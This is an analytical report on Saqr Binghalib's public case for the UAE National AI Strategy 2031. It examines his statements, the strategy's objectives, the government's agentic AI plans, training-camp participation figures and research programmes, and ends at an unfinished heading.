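# Saqr Binghalib's public case for the UAE National AI Strategy 2031

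## The strategy and Binghalib's part in it

The UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 (Strategy 2031) is a government plan to make the United Arab Emirates one of the world's leading countries in artificial intelligence by 2031. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced it in October 2017, and his Cabinet adopted it in April 2019. The job of carrying it out went to the government's Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications Office (AI Office), which Saqr Binghalib has run as executive director. He speaks for the office at conferences, training events and signing ceremonies, and most of what he says there reaches the public through the state-run Emirates News Agency (WAM).

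### Binghalib, his office and his minister

The UAE AI Office says on its website that it shapes policies, strategies and regulations in its three fields, and that it is responsible for meeting the goals of Strategy 2031 and the UAE Digital Economy Strategy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a catalogue of national AI policies. Its entry, *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025), also names the AI Office as responsible for developing and implementing the strategy. The entry is weaker confirmation of the office's role than it looks, because a national contact point submitted it.

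The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* divides the work among several bodies. A UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, with members from every emirate, oversees implementation. The AI Office brokers partnerships, helps other ministries use AI in their projects, and trains people. Binghalib's office is therefore responsible for the goals but depends on other bodies for much of the delivery, so a success in energy or health, for example, may not be the result of its work.

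Binghalib ranks below the minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama. According to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, Al Olama became the world's first Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in 2017 and took on the digital economy and remote work in July 2020. He has also been director general of the Prime Minister's Office since 2023. He signed the foreword to the strategy and usually announces policy, while Binghalib's post is administrative. Their division of labour showed in October 2023 at GITEX Global, a large technology fair in Dubai, where the minister signed an agreement with the chief executive of Core42, a technology company, and Binghalib signed one with the regional director of Code.org, which promotes computer science in schools. Both signings appear in the UAE AI Office's *Emirates Post launches first edition of 52nd National Day stamps*, an archive page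 named after its top item.

Binghalib held his post in August 2025, when Zawya's *UAE AI Camp concludes seventh edition with over 70 diverse workshops* gave him the title, but whether he still holds it in late 2026 is unconfirmed. On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed approved a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which will merge three government bodies' portfolios, as Global Government Forum's *UAE creates dedicated artificial intelligence and data authority* (2026) reported. According to the Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, the new body takes over the functions of the AI Office, the telecommunications regulator's digital government arm and the UAE Data Office. It reports directly to the Cabinet, and its duties include developing and leading the national AI strategy, which had been the AI Office's job. The announcement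 names Al Olama as chairman and does not mention Binghalib.

The AI Office was still leading the national AI training programme in August, after the June approval, according to Middle East AI News' *Eighth UAE AI Camp opens next week* (2026). On 14 October, Ibrahim (2026), in *Omar Al Olama*, still gave Al Olama the title of AI minister. It is unclear whether Binghalib, the executive director, moved into the authority with the rest of the office or left.

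### From announcement to adoption

The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), dated 18 October, presents the AI strategy as a major initiative within UAE Centennial 2071. That programme aims to make the UAE the best country in the world by 2071, a hundred years after its founding. Sheikh Mohammed described AI as the next wave after "Smart Government", a 2013 programme that extended the country's electronic public services. The ministry wrote of five "axes" of work and of potential savings of 50 per cent from less paperwork and simpler transactions. It also called the strategy the first of its kind in the region and the world, while Binghalib later claimed only that it was the first in the region.

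The 2017 text has no 2031 deadline. The deadline came with the fuller document, which followed a preview of the main elements at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2018. Officials seem to have finished this document in late 2018 or early 2019, since it mentions courses starting in the last quarter of 2018 and a pilot project that the AI Office had already launched at a United Nations forum that year. The Dubai Protocol Department's *UAE Cabinet adopts National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031* (2019), a brief notice of 21 April, records the Cabinet's approval.

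The strategy states its goal in three different ways. In his foreword, Al Olama wrote of becoming "one of the leading nations in AI by 2031" and of generating up to AED 335 billion in extra growth. In the executive summary, the goal is for the UAE to become *the* world leader by the same year. A few pages later, the strategy limits that goal to technologies and sectors where the country has special assets or opportunities. A country could easily meet the first goal without meeting the second, and whether it meets the third depends on which fields one picks.

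### The eight objectives

A chart in the document arranges the eight objectives in layers. Reputation sits at the top, three kinds of AI activity come below it, and talent, research, data and governance form the foundation. In order, with at least one measure for each, they are:

1. *Build a reputation as an AI destination.* The government planned a brand called UAI, with a "Seal of Approval" for safe, efficient and verified AI. The seal would exist at four levels: public sector, private sector, institution and product.
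2. *Increase the UAE's competitive assets in priority sectors through deployment of AI.* Here the main tool is the pilot project, which the government would either fund or broker. In an early case the AI Office paid for research into an algorithm that detects tuberculosis from X-rays.
3. *Develop a fertile ecosystem for AI.* An "applied AI accelerator" would give start-ups incubator funding and mentoring.
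4. *Adopt AI across customer services to improve lives and government.* Under a scheme of National AI Challenges, the best ideas for tackling the country's particular problems would win money, mentoring and access to data. The problems the government had in mind included obesity, road deaths and poor air quality.
5. *Attract and train talent for future jobs enabled by AI.* The AI Office would give extra AI training to a third of each year's graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, or 2,000 students.
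6. *Bring world-leading research capability to work with target industries.* The measures are a Key Thinkers Program, a National Virtual AI Institute and an AI Library.
7. *Provide the data and infrastructure that a test bed for AI needs.* The example in the chart is secure data infrastructure, and data sharing goes with it.
8. *Ensure strong governance and effective regulation.* The most ambitious measure is an Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence. In the OECD's entry this is a body that would help governments and companies to understand AI and its effects, and it would grow out of an existing international roundtable.

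Of these measures, only the training of graduates has a numerical target. A government can launch the others, but there is no stated figure for judging their results. The first objective is even harder to assess because, by the government's own account, it relies heavily on success in the other seven.

### The priority sectors and the reasons for them

The second objective refers to priority sectors, and the government named five: Resources & Energy, Logistics & Transport, Tourism & Hospitality, Healthcare, and Cybersecurity. The government estimated that the biggest gains from AI would come in finance, resources, construction and retail trade, but of those four only resources is on the list. Besides the size of the expected gains, it looked for national assets that a pilot project could draw on.

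Energy is the easiest case to make. The UAE was the world's fifth-largest oil exporter, its extraction industry already used modelling software, and the move to renewable power and more efficient desalination would create more uses for AI. The government put the potential gain in resources and utilities at AED 91 billion. It put the figure for logistics at AED 19 billion, and the argument there rested on traffic and location. About 60 million people a year passed through Dubai's airport and 26 million through Abu Dhabi's, while the port of Jebel Ali was the largest marine terminal in the Middle East. Companies could test AI at such sites for baggage handling, boarding or air traffic management.

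The case for tourism is weaker than the government's figure of AED 136 billion suggests. That figure is the potential gain across all services and trade, including hotels and tour operators. Tourism is linked to the rest by an expected spillover, in which AI that predicts what tourists need might later serve customers in other businesses. This is plausible, but the document contains no estimate of how much of the AED 136 billion would come from it.

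The strategy refers to three "emerging" sectors but describes only two, healthcare and cybersecurity. In healthcare, the government expected few opportunities but thought that some could be world-leading, particularly in rare diseases. Dubai was planning to sequence whole genomes across its population, and its residents' diversity would make the data useful to researchers. The strategy included cybersecurity as "a strategic imperative", given the rise of AI. The country could also build on the regional offices of firms such as SAP and Microsoft and a growing number of smaller security companies.

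The five priority sectors differ from those in the original 2017 announcement, which listed transport, healthcare, space exploration, smart consumption, water, technology, education and agriculture. Transport and healthcare remained priorities, and water moved under energy. Space, education and agriculture dropped out, while tourism and cybersecurity were added. The government expected further changes as the economy matured, so a project outside the five sectors does not depart from the strategy.

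### The record of Binghalib's public statements

Binghalib spoke, or reporters credited him with remarks, on five documented occasions between December 2022 and August 2025. There may well be others, including in the gaps between those dates. His name also appears as "Saqr bin Ghalib" and, in Arabic, as صقر بن غالب.

- **December 2022.** He addressed a session on data and AI in public services, which India's G20 secretariat and foreign ministry hosted with a think tank and two United Nations bodies. The account stands under the date 23 December in the UAE AI Office's *UAE leadership believes in adopting advanced technology to explore futuristic approaches* (2022), another archive page. It is all paraphrase.
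- **Probably December 2022.** The same page has remarks, again in paraphrase, on a blockchain and AI course for employees of the bank ADCB. They have no date or headline of their own.
- **Between December 2022 and November 2023.** He represented the AI Office in Lucknow at the first meeting of the G20's Digital Economy Working Group. Unlock Blockchain, a trade news site, paraphrased him at length in an undated article. The range given here is that of India's G20 presidency.
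- **16–20 October 2023.** At GITEX Global he signed the agreement with Code.org and supplied a direct quotation.
- **August 2025.** He commented on the close of the seventh UAE AI Camp, a series of workshops for children, students and employees. The Zawya report gives no year, but Aletihad (2025), on a page dated 11 August, described a camp with the same seven themes.

None of these is an interview. Nobody in them puts a question to him, or asks him to defend a figure.

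The dates are easy to misread because the AI Office's archive pages run separate news items together. The Code.org story appears under a heading for 25 December, directly below an item about postage stamps, and only its reference to GITEX shows that the signing took place two months earlier. The remarks on the bank course follow an item about a maker of identity documents, with no break between them.

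In Zawya's report on the 2025 camp, Binghalib praises a learning environment "where theory meets hands-on practice". In the version on Emirates7, another news site, the camp "combines theoretical learning with practical application". The two versions make the same point in different words, so neither phrase can safely be attributed to him. Some of the language may not have started with him, since much of it reads like the AI Office's standard wording, which reporters attribute to whichever official was present. In the item on the bank course, he says that "adopting advanced technology is a top priority" for the government, and on the same archive page Al Olama says almost exactly this about a different event. In Aletihad's article on the 2025 camp, Abdulrahman Al Mahmoud, another director at the office, explains how the camp reflects the leadership's vision. Zawya's account of Binghalib's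 remarks ends with much the same point.

The only direct quotation from Binghalib, from 2023, is about partnerships and talent. He says that "we are committed to fostering a robust digital infrastructure within our nation" and does not mention Strategy 2031. The Lucknow article attributes remarks on digital identity and training to him, but it attributes its account of the strategy's achievements to "the AI Office". The G20 session of December 2022 is the only one of the five occasions on which a reporter attributes a description of the strategy to Binghalib himself, and that description is one sentence about making the UAE a hub for AI in government services. The rest of his case for the strategy consists of what he says about particular services and training schemes.

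## Government services, priority sectors and data rules

Binghalib made his case for AI in government mainly in two speeches to G20 audiences, one in December 2022 and the other in Lucknow. He described Strategy 2031 in terms of public services and drew most of his evidence from government. He can fairly be read as arguing that the state should adopt AI before companies do, though he did not say so outright in either speech.

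### The argument of December 2022

According to the UAE AI Office, at the December session on data for development Binghalib began by saying that the government already had a large digital database and could deliver services through smartphones and 4G and 5G networks. He then described the strategy, "the first of its kind in the region", as a way to make the UAE a hub for AI that provides government services and helps draw up development plans. He also said that government decision-makers and experts would need digital skills to find new solutions to the problems covered by the UN's development goals.

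It is reasonable to argue that a government that holds the data and runs the services can try AI on them without waiting for a market to develop, and that officials who understand the technology are harder for suppliers to mislead. Binghalib spelled out neither point, at least in the AI Office's paraphrase. Nor did he name a public service that AI had made faster, cheaper or more accurate. Being first in the region doesn't show that the strategy has worked.

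### The Lucknow figures

In his Lucknow speech, Binghalib gave figures on public services, which Zawya's report paraphrases. The report quotes him directly in two passages about training and education, so the GITEX statement is not the only direct quotation from him.

He said that the UAE had ranked first in its region and 13th in the world in the 2022 E-Government Development Index, a United Nations ranking of 193 countries. The United Nations' country data page, *United Arab Emirates*, confirms the world rank and puts the country 11th in 2024, the latest edition shown there. The UAE Government's *The UN E-Government Survey* lists the index's three components as online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital. A country can therefore rise in the ranking without using AI, for example by putting more forms online, extending its mobile networks or keeping children in school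 for longer.

The timing of the UAE's rise also gives little support to the idea that the strategy caused it. The country rose from 49th in 2010 to 21st in 2018, before the Cabinet adopted Strategy 2031. It was still 21st in 2020, then reached 13th in 2022 and 11th in 2024. Places near the top are harder to gain, so the recent progress may be better than it looks, but the rise began long before the country had an AI strategy. Its rank in a companion index, on citizens' participation online, fell from 18th in 2022 to 37th in 2024. Binghalib spoke before that fall, but repeating his claim now without mentioning it would leave out relevant evidence.

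He also said that a group of digital identity tools, made up of a digital wallet, electronic signatures and certificates, and UAE Pass (the national login), served more than 6,000 services from more than 130 public and private organisations. Later counts for UAE Pass alone are hard to reconcile. The Government of Dubai reports more than 15,000 services from over 130 government bodies and 118 private institutions. Gulf News' *340 entities, including 118 private sector firms, now offer services* gives the same number of private firms but a much higher total, so the sources seem to differ on which public bodies to count. Another Gulf News article, *How to use UAE Pass to access 5,000 government and private services*, gives fewer services than Binghalib did in Lucknow. The number of participating organisations has probably grown since he spoke, but these figures are too inconsistent to give a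 growth rate. Aletihad (2026) put registered users at more than 12 million in August, which measures accounts rather than how often people use them.

UAE Pass uses some AI. According to the UAE Government's *The UAE Pass app*, face recognition lets a new user create a verified account in under five minutes without visiting a service centre. But this is only the registration step. The thousands of services available through the app may be ordinary web forms, and counting them shows how much of government is online. To show use of AI, Binghalib would have needed to count the services in which a model does some of the work, and to measure what changed for the public, such as waiting times or errors. The telecommunications regulator, Digital Dubai and an Abu Dhabi department also launched the app as a joint project in 2018, before the Cabinet adopted the strategy.

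The two figures are still relevant to his argument because they show that the government had done the preparatory work for AI, which can do little with a paper application from someone it cannot identify.

### Health, climate and banking

Binghalib has said little about particular sectors. In December 2022 he mentioned a recent study of climate change in the UAE, but the AI Office's account doesn't give its title or findings. He also mentioned Health Ministry staff who had graduated from an AI programme and worked on using the country's data to build algorithms for preventing disease. When discussing the course for the bank ADCB, he spoke of training specialists to design cybersecurity for blockchain systems.

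Of these subjects, only health and cybersecurity are on the strategy's list of priority sectors, though climate overlaps with energy. The reports of his speeches contain nothing specific on energy, transport or tourism, the other three priority sectors.

His audiences partly explain this, since disease and climate are natural topics for a session on development goals, and security is a natural topic for a bank. Still, his best example, the health project, is the work of people on a training programme, and the AI Office does not say in its account whether any doctor or clinic has used the result.

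### Ethics, data law and severe risks

Binghalib made his one recorded remark on regulation straight after the health example. In the AI Office's paraphrase, he said the power of AI makes it a priority to set AI ethics and data privacy laws for storing data and "transforming it across borders", presumably meaning transferring it. The order of his remarks suggests he reasoned that an algorithm that predicts disease needs many people's medical records, and that a country loses much of its control over such records once they are abroad.

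Cross-border data was also a trade matter at the time. In late 2022, Al Olama and American officials signed a joint statement on it, which the same archive page covers. They wanted to protect privacy while making transfers between countries with different laws easier, to support the digital economy. Binghalib's remark is consistent with this and does not necessarily mean he wanted less data to leave the country.

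The strategy's eighth objective, on governance and regulation, is broader than his remark and includes a planned international panel that he did not mention. The UAE's main privacy law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021 on the Protection of Personal Data, took effect in January 2022, before he spoke. It sets conditions for sending personal data abroad. As enacted, it does not apply to government data or to public bodies that process personal data, so it does not cover the state, which is the most important user in Binghalib's argument. It also excludes health and banking data that have their own laws. A 2019 federal law generally bars the transfer of health data out of the country.

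In 2024 the government added the UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence, which lists twelve principles, including privacy and human oversight, but carries no penalties. The 2026 rules are more concrete, and several deal with the state's own data. In April the Cabinet approved a policy under which public bodies collect data once and share it with each other, with safeguards for privacy and security, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In May ministers approved a national policy on AI in health and the drafting of a federal law on the same subject, according to the office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The law will cover licensing, data governance, legal liability and patients' rights. Of these measures, it comes closest to what Binghalib called for in 2022,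 but it had not yet been written in May.

The new AI and Data Authority will be able to propose legislation, set standards for data and AI, and make sure federal bodies follow them. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), a law firm's note, ranks its creation among the country's most consequential regulatory moves in technology. The authority must also increase the digital economy's share of national output, according to the Dubai Media Office, so it will both promote and regulate AI.

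In the documented record, Binghalib has not spoken about severe risks from AI, such as people losing control of advanced systems or using them for large-scale attacks. His remarks on cybersecurity are about protecting banks. He has given no interview in which someone could have asked him about severe risks, so his silence doesn't mean he dismisses them.

Other officials have said more. In July 2026 Al Olama told a UN meeting that "tyrannical AI" was avoidable (Combs, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*, 2026). In October, according to Ibrahim, he said that accountability and risk-based oversight must establish trust in AI before it gets broader powers to decide. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said in January that AI may inform decisions but that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026).

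### Chief AI officers and the plan for agentic AI

Since Binghalib spoke about decision-makers' skills, the government has created the post of chief AI officer in federal ministries and other public bodies. Dubai's crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, met more than 20 of these officers in November 2025. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with Chief AI Officers of government entities* (2025), their job is to advance the use of AI in government operations, and their leadership training and a study trip to the United States support the aims of Strategy 2031.

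In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed announced a much larger commitment. Within two years, the government would move 50 per cent of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. He said these systems can act "without human intervention", which is hard to reconcile with what Al Hammadi had said three months earlier. He also said the government would assess ministers and directors general on how fast they adopt the technology. This may speed up adoption, but it also gives them a reason to count adoption generously, and under the May framework each ministry's team helps set the targets and indicators for its own work.

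In the same week of May as the framework, the government launched its first four agents. The National described what each of them does:

- The *procurement* agent helps purchasing teams to find suppliers and speeds up their work.
- The *tax audit* agent helps to verify and review data.
- The *customer happiness* agent finds information for service staff, so that they can answer the public faster.
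- The *technical support* agent manages IT services and helps technicians to fix faults.

As described, the agents mostly assist employees. This is a sensible place to start, but it falls far short of the "autonomous execution and decision-making" announced in April.

In June more than 300 people from 50 federal bodies attended a workshop on the plan, as Aletihad reported in *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities* (2026). Each body had to choose a service or process, redesign it around agentic AI and launch it within 90 days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government*. If the 90 days began at the workshop, they ended around 8 September. A day later the radio station TAG 91.1 reported in *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project* (2026) that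 in the first phase the government had built up its capabilities, surveyed its services and set priorities. The report gave no figure for how many of the 50 bodies had launched anything.

By then the plan had also moved beyond routine services. In August officials began work on using agents in policy-making and foresight, under the motto "human leads, AI enables" (Middle East AI News, *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*, 2026). In September Sheikh Mohammed introduced an AI adviser for the Cabinet (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026).

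A full strategy for agentic AI came only on 25 November. On that day, according to Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026), the Cabinet approved it together with FedAI, a shared and secure platform on which public bodies can build and run agents. Ministers also reviewed the plan for Mira, a personal assistant through which people will be able to request any federal service in their own words. It is due in March 2027. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, listed the strategy's main targets:

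| Area | Target |
|---|---|
| Training | 80,000 federal employees |
| Time needed for government operations and for developing strategies | At least 50 per cent less |
| Quality and accuracy of government outputs | 90 per cent better |
| Agentic AI models and systems on secure government infrastructure | At least 90 per cent |

The target for quality and accuracy is the weakest of these because it means little without a baseline. An office that already gets 95 per cent of its decisions right cannot become 90 per cent more accurate, though it could make 90 per cent fewer mistakes.

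The training target dates from May, when the Cabinet launched the programme. In late November the government was still signing up companies to deliver it, nine in all, including Microsoft, Oracle and the Emirati firm Presight (Ata, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, 2026). Seven months into the two years, the government could cite four agents, a Cabinet adviser, a platform with 17 partners and a strategy. The November reports do not include the number of employees trained or the share of services that have moved to agentic AI.

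Binghalib has not visibly helped present any of this. Sheikh Mohammed announced the plan, and Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and deputy prime minister, oversees it. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the committee that carries it out and speaks for it most often. Ohood Al Roumi, the minister of state for government development, speaks about the training, and Sheikh Hamdan announced the 17 partners, with Al Olama beside him.

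## Talent and research programmes

Binghalib has spoken publicly about training much more often than about agentic AI. Besides the five occasions listed earlier, the UAE AI Office reported remarks he made at a workshop on remote work in September 2022 and at a graduation ceremony for student programmers that October. Six of the seven occasions related to AI or coding skills, and at four of them he spoke about a particular training or education scheme.

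Binghalib probably speaks about training so often mainly because of his job. The AI Office relies on other bodies for most projects, but it runs its own training through the National Program for Artificial Intelligence and the National Program for Coders. Courses also end in ceremonies where an official has to speak. How often he talks about training is therefore poor evidence that he thinks it matters more than data or regulation.

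### How training fits the strategy

Binghalib usually connects training to the country's standing in the world rather than to a numbered objective. In Lucknow he said the people his office had trained reflected the leadership's belief that digital skills can keep the UAE among the pioneers of AI. Zawya's account of his remarks on the 2025 camp ends with the idea that the nation's greatest investment is in people.

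The UAE Government made a fuller case in the strategy document, under the fifth objective, on talent. It estimated that existing technology could automate about 43 per cent of work activities in the country. Almost 300,000 jobs in administration and government might be affected, about 125,000 of them held by UAE nationals. Around 70 per cent of Emiratis worked in the public sector, and 60 per cent of the workforce had low digital skills. Training therefore had two purposes: to help ordinary workers cope with automation, and to produce specialists who could build AI systems. Binghalib speaks mostly about the second purpose and about opportunities for the young. In the reports of his remarks, he does not mention job losses. Al Olama addressed them in October 2023, when he announced a scheme to retrain employees, teach them to use AI tools or let those close to retirement leave early.

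The case for the sixth objective, on research, began with a shortage of researchers. By the government's figures, full-time researchers made up 0.19 per cent of the UAE's population, against 0.69 per cent in South Korea. The country was too young to have a strong academic tradition, so it would have to bring in researchers from abroad. Binghalib himself has said little about research. He came closest to discussing it at the October 2022 ceremony marking the end of a project on Arabic language processing.

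### What participants do

The UAE AI Camp, held every summer, is the largest of the schemes and the one most directly tied to the strategy, where the government cites the first camp, in 2018, as public AI training. In 2022 children made "MicroPets", toys that respond to light, movement and sound, while their parents could learn about online safety. The 2025 camp had more than 70 sessions, nine of them online, and children worked with robotic kits that had sensors and cameras. Adults attended two workshops on AI agents in government, held with the secretariat of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Gulf states, and learned to judge whether an agent could replace or support a person in a given role, according to Gulf Today's *UAE AI Camp 2025 hosts two workshops* (2025).

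CodersHQ hosts meetings, workshops and tests for programmers. In October 2022 the AI Office reported that more than 500 coders had passed an assessment there, which it ran with the bank Emirates NBD to prepare young Emiratis for internships. The UAE government wants the wider National Program for Coders to attract and train 100,000 coders, create 1,000 digital companies within five years and raise investment in start-ups from AED 1.5 billion to AED 4 billion. The programme was already a partner in the 2021 camp, so the five years are now over. The government's description of the programme, dated July 2026, lists the targets but no results.

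Sibaq Lahja, which means "dialect race" in Arabic, was a two-month CodersHQ programme with the American network equipment company Cisco. University students and other young people first took courses in Python, machine learning and deep learning. They then looked for ways to make AI systems process Arabic, which is hard because spoken dialects differ from each other and from the written standard. The AI Office said the winning team of five "achieved 95 percent" in applying what they had learned, but did not explain what the percentage measured. If it was a model's accuracy, it means little without the task, the test data and a score for existing software. At the ceremony Binghalib praised the project as an example of government working with business, but did not say whether anyone would use the students' work.

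The Code.org agreement of October 2023 focused on younger learners and publicity. The AI Office agreed to support Hour of Code, Code.org's campaign of short introductory lessons, and to link it to the UAE's annual coding day on 29 October. The AI Office and Code.org also planned a coding workshop for students of various ages. The AI Office's account includes no target for the number of schools or students.

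The programme for officials is the most demanding scheme for which Binghalib's office has published details. Academics from the University of Oxford teach it through the university's Kellogg College, and participants follow either a technical or an entrepreneurship track. They learn to assess information about AI systems and the security and ethical problems they raise, and finish with a project. This closely follows the strategy, in which the government promised advanced courses with a project related to each participant's job and wanted all of its senior leaders trained in AI.

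### Counting the participants

Zawya quoted Binghalib as saying in Lucknow that the UAE had more than 400 government employees, decision-makers and experts versed in AI "through the participation of more than 22,000 people" in the camp and CodersHQ. He or the reporter probably combined two separate figures. The wording implies that the 400 learned about AI at the camp or CodersHQ, but they more likely took the Oxford-taught programme or similar courses.

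The figure of 400 is hard to reconstruct. The programme's fourth cohort graduated in August 2022 with 60 members. Four cohorts of that size would total only 240, so either the earlier ones were larger or the figure includes other training. The fourth cohort also included members from the airline Emirates, so not all graduates are civil servants. Since Binghalib did not say how many senior officials the government has, the figure does not show how close the government is to training all of them.

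The 22,000 figure is easier to trace. Al Jundi's *National Programme for Artificial Intelligence concludes UAE AI CAMP 3.0* reports more than 15,000 students for the first three camps, and Zawya's *UAE AI Camp fourth edition developed more than 7750 students and experts* reports more than 7,750 participants for the fourth. The total is more than 22,750, so the camp alone accounts for Binghalib's figure, which would include almost nobody from CodersHQ. He may have named both because some of the fourth camp's workshops took place at CodersHQ.

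Later totals appear in Asian Lite's *Thousands take part in UAE AI Camp* (2023), Gulf Today's *UAE AI Camp kicks off its sixth edition* (2024) and Aletihad's *Seventh edition of UAE AI Camp Kicks off to empower future innovators* (2025). The whole series looks like this:

| Camp | Participants that year | Total since launch |
|---|---|---|
| First (2018) | More than 5,000 | Same |
| Second | No separate figure | No separate figure |
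| Third (2021) | 5,000 | More than 15,000 |
| Fourth (2022) | More than 7,750 | About 22,750, by addition |
| Fifth (2023) | More than 8,000 | More than 30,000 |
| Sixth (2024) | Up to about 4,000, by subtraction | More than 34,000 |
| Seventh (2025) | No separate figure | More than 34,000 |

The figures are consistent up to 2023, but growth then seems to slow sharply and stop. In July 2025, Aletihad gave a total of 34,000 participants for the six camps before that summer's. Zawya repeated it in August, when the seventh camp had finished, and a year later Al Bayan's *مخيم الإمارات للذكاء الاصطناعي 2026 ينطلق بمحتوى متجدد وشراكات عالمية* (2026) gave the same total for all seven. The seventh camp had more than 70 sessions and must have had some participants, so the organisers probably never updated the number. Middle East AI News' *UAE AI Camp attracts 34,000 participants* wrongly gave it as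 the attendance at the seventh camp alone, which would make that camp more than four times as large as any other with a published figure.

The totals of 15,000, 22,000 and 34,000 are cumulative, so they cannot be read as a growth rate. It's also unclear what the organisers count. The 15,000 were "students", while later totals include entrepreneurs, coding experts and other adults. In 2023 Al Olama spoke of registrations for in-person and online activities, and some people who register never take part.

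Double counting is another possible problem. After a month, Unlock Blockchain reported that the first camp had hosted over 600 Emirati students. The attendance it gave for five sessions, run by IBM (twice), SAP, Microsoft and the ride-hailing company Careem, adds up to 1,483. If the same 600 students filled the sessions, each went to about two and a half on average, and adding up attendance would give more than twice as many participants as there were people. Nobody has shown that the later totals are inflated this way, but none of the reports rules it out. Someone who came back every summer might also be counted several times.

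Even a perfect headcount would be a poor measure of skill. A child who makes a toy pet and an engineer who spends weeks on machine learning each count as one participant. Most people who try an introductory exercise don't become programmers, but after the 2022 coding day Al Olama called more than 100,000 "participations" in a public campaign a positive sign that the UAE could reach the world's highest number of coders per head.

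Some of the office's partners have run courses that would support a stronger claim. Facebook's part of the 2021 camp took 50 people from 700 applicants. A three-month Samsung course, which the AI Office backed in late 2022, required some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and awarded certificates only to participants who completed its tasks and quizzes. For courses like these, the office could publish completion rates and ask graduates a year later whether they work in AI. The CodersHQ assessment comes closest to this, but the report of it does not say how many people sat the test or how many of them were then hired by companies. The figures also cannot be used to measure progress towards the strategy's target of 2,000 graduates a year, because the organisers do not count science and engineering graduates separately.

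The eighth camp ran from 17 to 29 August 2026, much shorter than the five weeks planned for 2024. Google, Microsoft and Intel were among the partners, and topics ranged from password protection and spotting fraud to the use of AI in legal work. Al Bayan quoted Al Mahmoud, the director who had also spoken for the camp in 2025, rather than Binghalib. The clearest result so far is from a hackathon on the future of transport, which the AI Office held with Ajman's transport authority. Aletihad reported 50 participants and three winning projects. That is a small number of people next to 34,000, but it is clear what they did. No total for the whole camp has appeared yet.

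### Universities and research

On research, the AI Office's presentation in Lucknow cited MBZUAI, AI labs at four other universities and a planned campus of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IIT).

MBZUAI, an Abu Dhabi university that taught only graduate students for most of its short history, has the strongest results. The Abu Dhabi Media Office reported 104 graduates in 2025, the university's largest class until then, of whom 91 earned master's degrees and 13 earned doctorates. Twenty were Emirati, including the first Emirati to earn a doctorate there. Of the university's 316 alumni, 80 per cent had stayed in the UAE in the first year after graduating. This is better evidence than any of the camp figures, because each graduate has completed a degree and the university has followed them afterwards. But the 80 per cent includes people who went on to a doctorate or founded a start-up as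 well as those with jobs, and it doesn't show how many remain after several years.

Although MBZUAI opened only recently, CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments by their papers at leading conferences, has placed it among the world's top 20 in AI. The site credits professors' earlier papers to their current employer, so a new university can climb quickly by hiring established researchers. The ranking therefore reflects recruitment more than home-grown talent, but that is still a gain for a country that set out to import researchers. MBZUAI has also done practical work on Arabic, on a far larger scale than Sibaq Lahja. In 2023 it released Jais, an Arabic and English language model, with the Emirati company Inception and the American chip maker Cerebras.

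It is debatable how much of this can be credited to Strategy 2031. The strategy did not include MBZUAI among the measures under its research objective. The government had praised Britain's Alan Turing Institute, a partnership of existing universities, for avoiding the overheads of "a new university-scale institution", but Abu Dhabi then set up MBZUAI as a new university. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority, chairs its board, so the AI Office can cite MBZUAI as a national success but can hardly claim it as its own.

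The other labs are at United Arab Emirates University, Khalifa University, New York University Abu Dhabi and Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi. The AI Office listed them without any papers, patents or products, so the list is weak evidence of progress. Some of the work also came before the strategy. New York University Abu Dhabi's CAMeL Lab, a leading centre for Arabic language processing, dates from 2014, although the AI Office did not say which lab there it meant.

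The AI Office expected the Indian campus to be the first IIT campus outside India and said it would strengthen research on language processing. IIT Madras opened a campus in Zanzibar in November 2023, a few months before IIT Delhi began teaching in Abu Dhabi in early 2024. The first course in Abu Dhabi was a master's degree in energy transition and sustainability, and undergraduate degrees in computer science and energy engineering followed later that year. The campus may still produce language researchers, but its early courses had at least as much to do with energy.

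The three research measures the government did promise in the strategy are harder to find. The AI Office was to begin work on the National Virtual AI Institute by surveying the country's research capacity, and then bring local and foreign experts together in a network, with an emphasis on work that industry could use. The Key Thinkers Program would bring leading researchers to the country to give lectures and workshops, with incentives to run projects with local universities and companies. The AI Library would be an open-access collection of research in Arabic and English, and the government also planned to publish accessible summaries of the work it funded.

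It is unclear whether any of the three ever started. Binghalib mentions none of them in his documented remarks. They are also missing from Zawya's account of the achievements his office presented in Lucknow, about four years after the Cabinet adopted the strategy. A working institute or library would have been an obvious achievement to include. MBZUAI may have made two of the three less necessary, since a university can bring experts together and host visiting researchers. It is a poorer substitute for the library, which was also meant for people outside universities, including those who prefer to read about AI in Arabic.

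## How outside observers judge the strategy's progress

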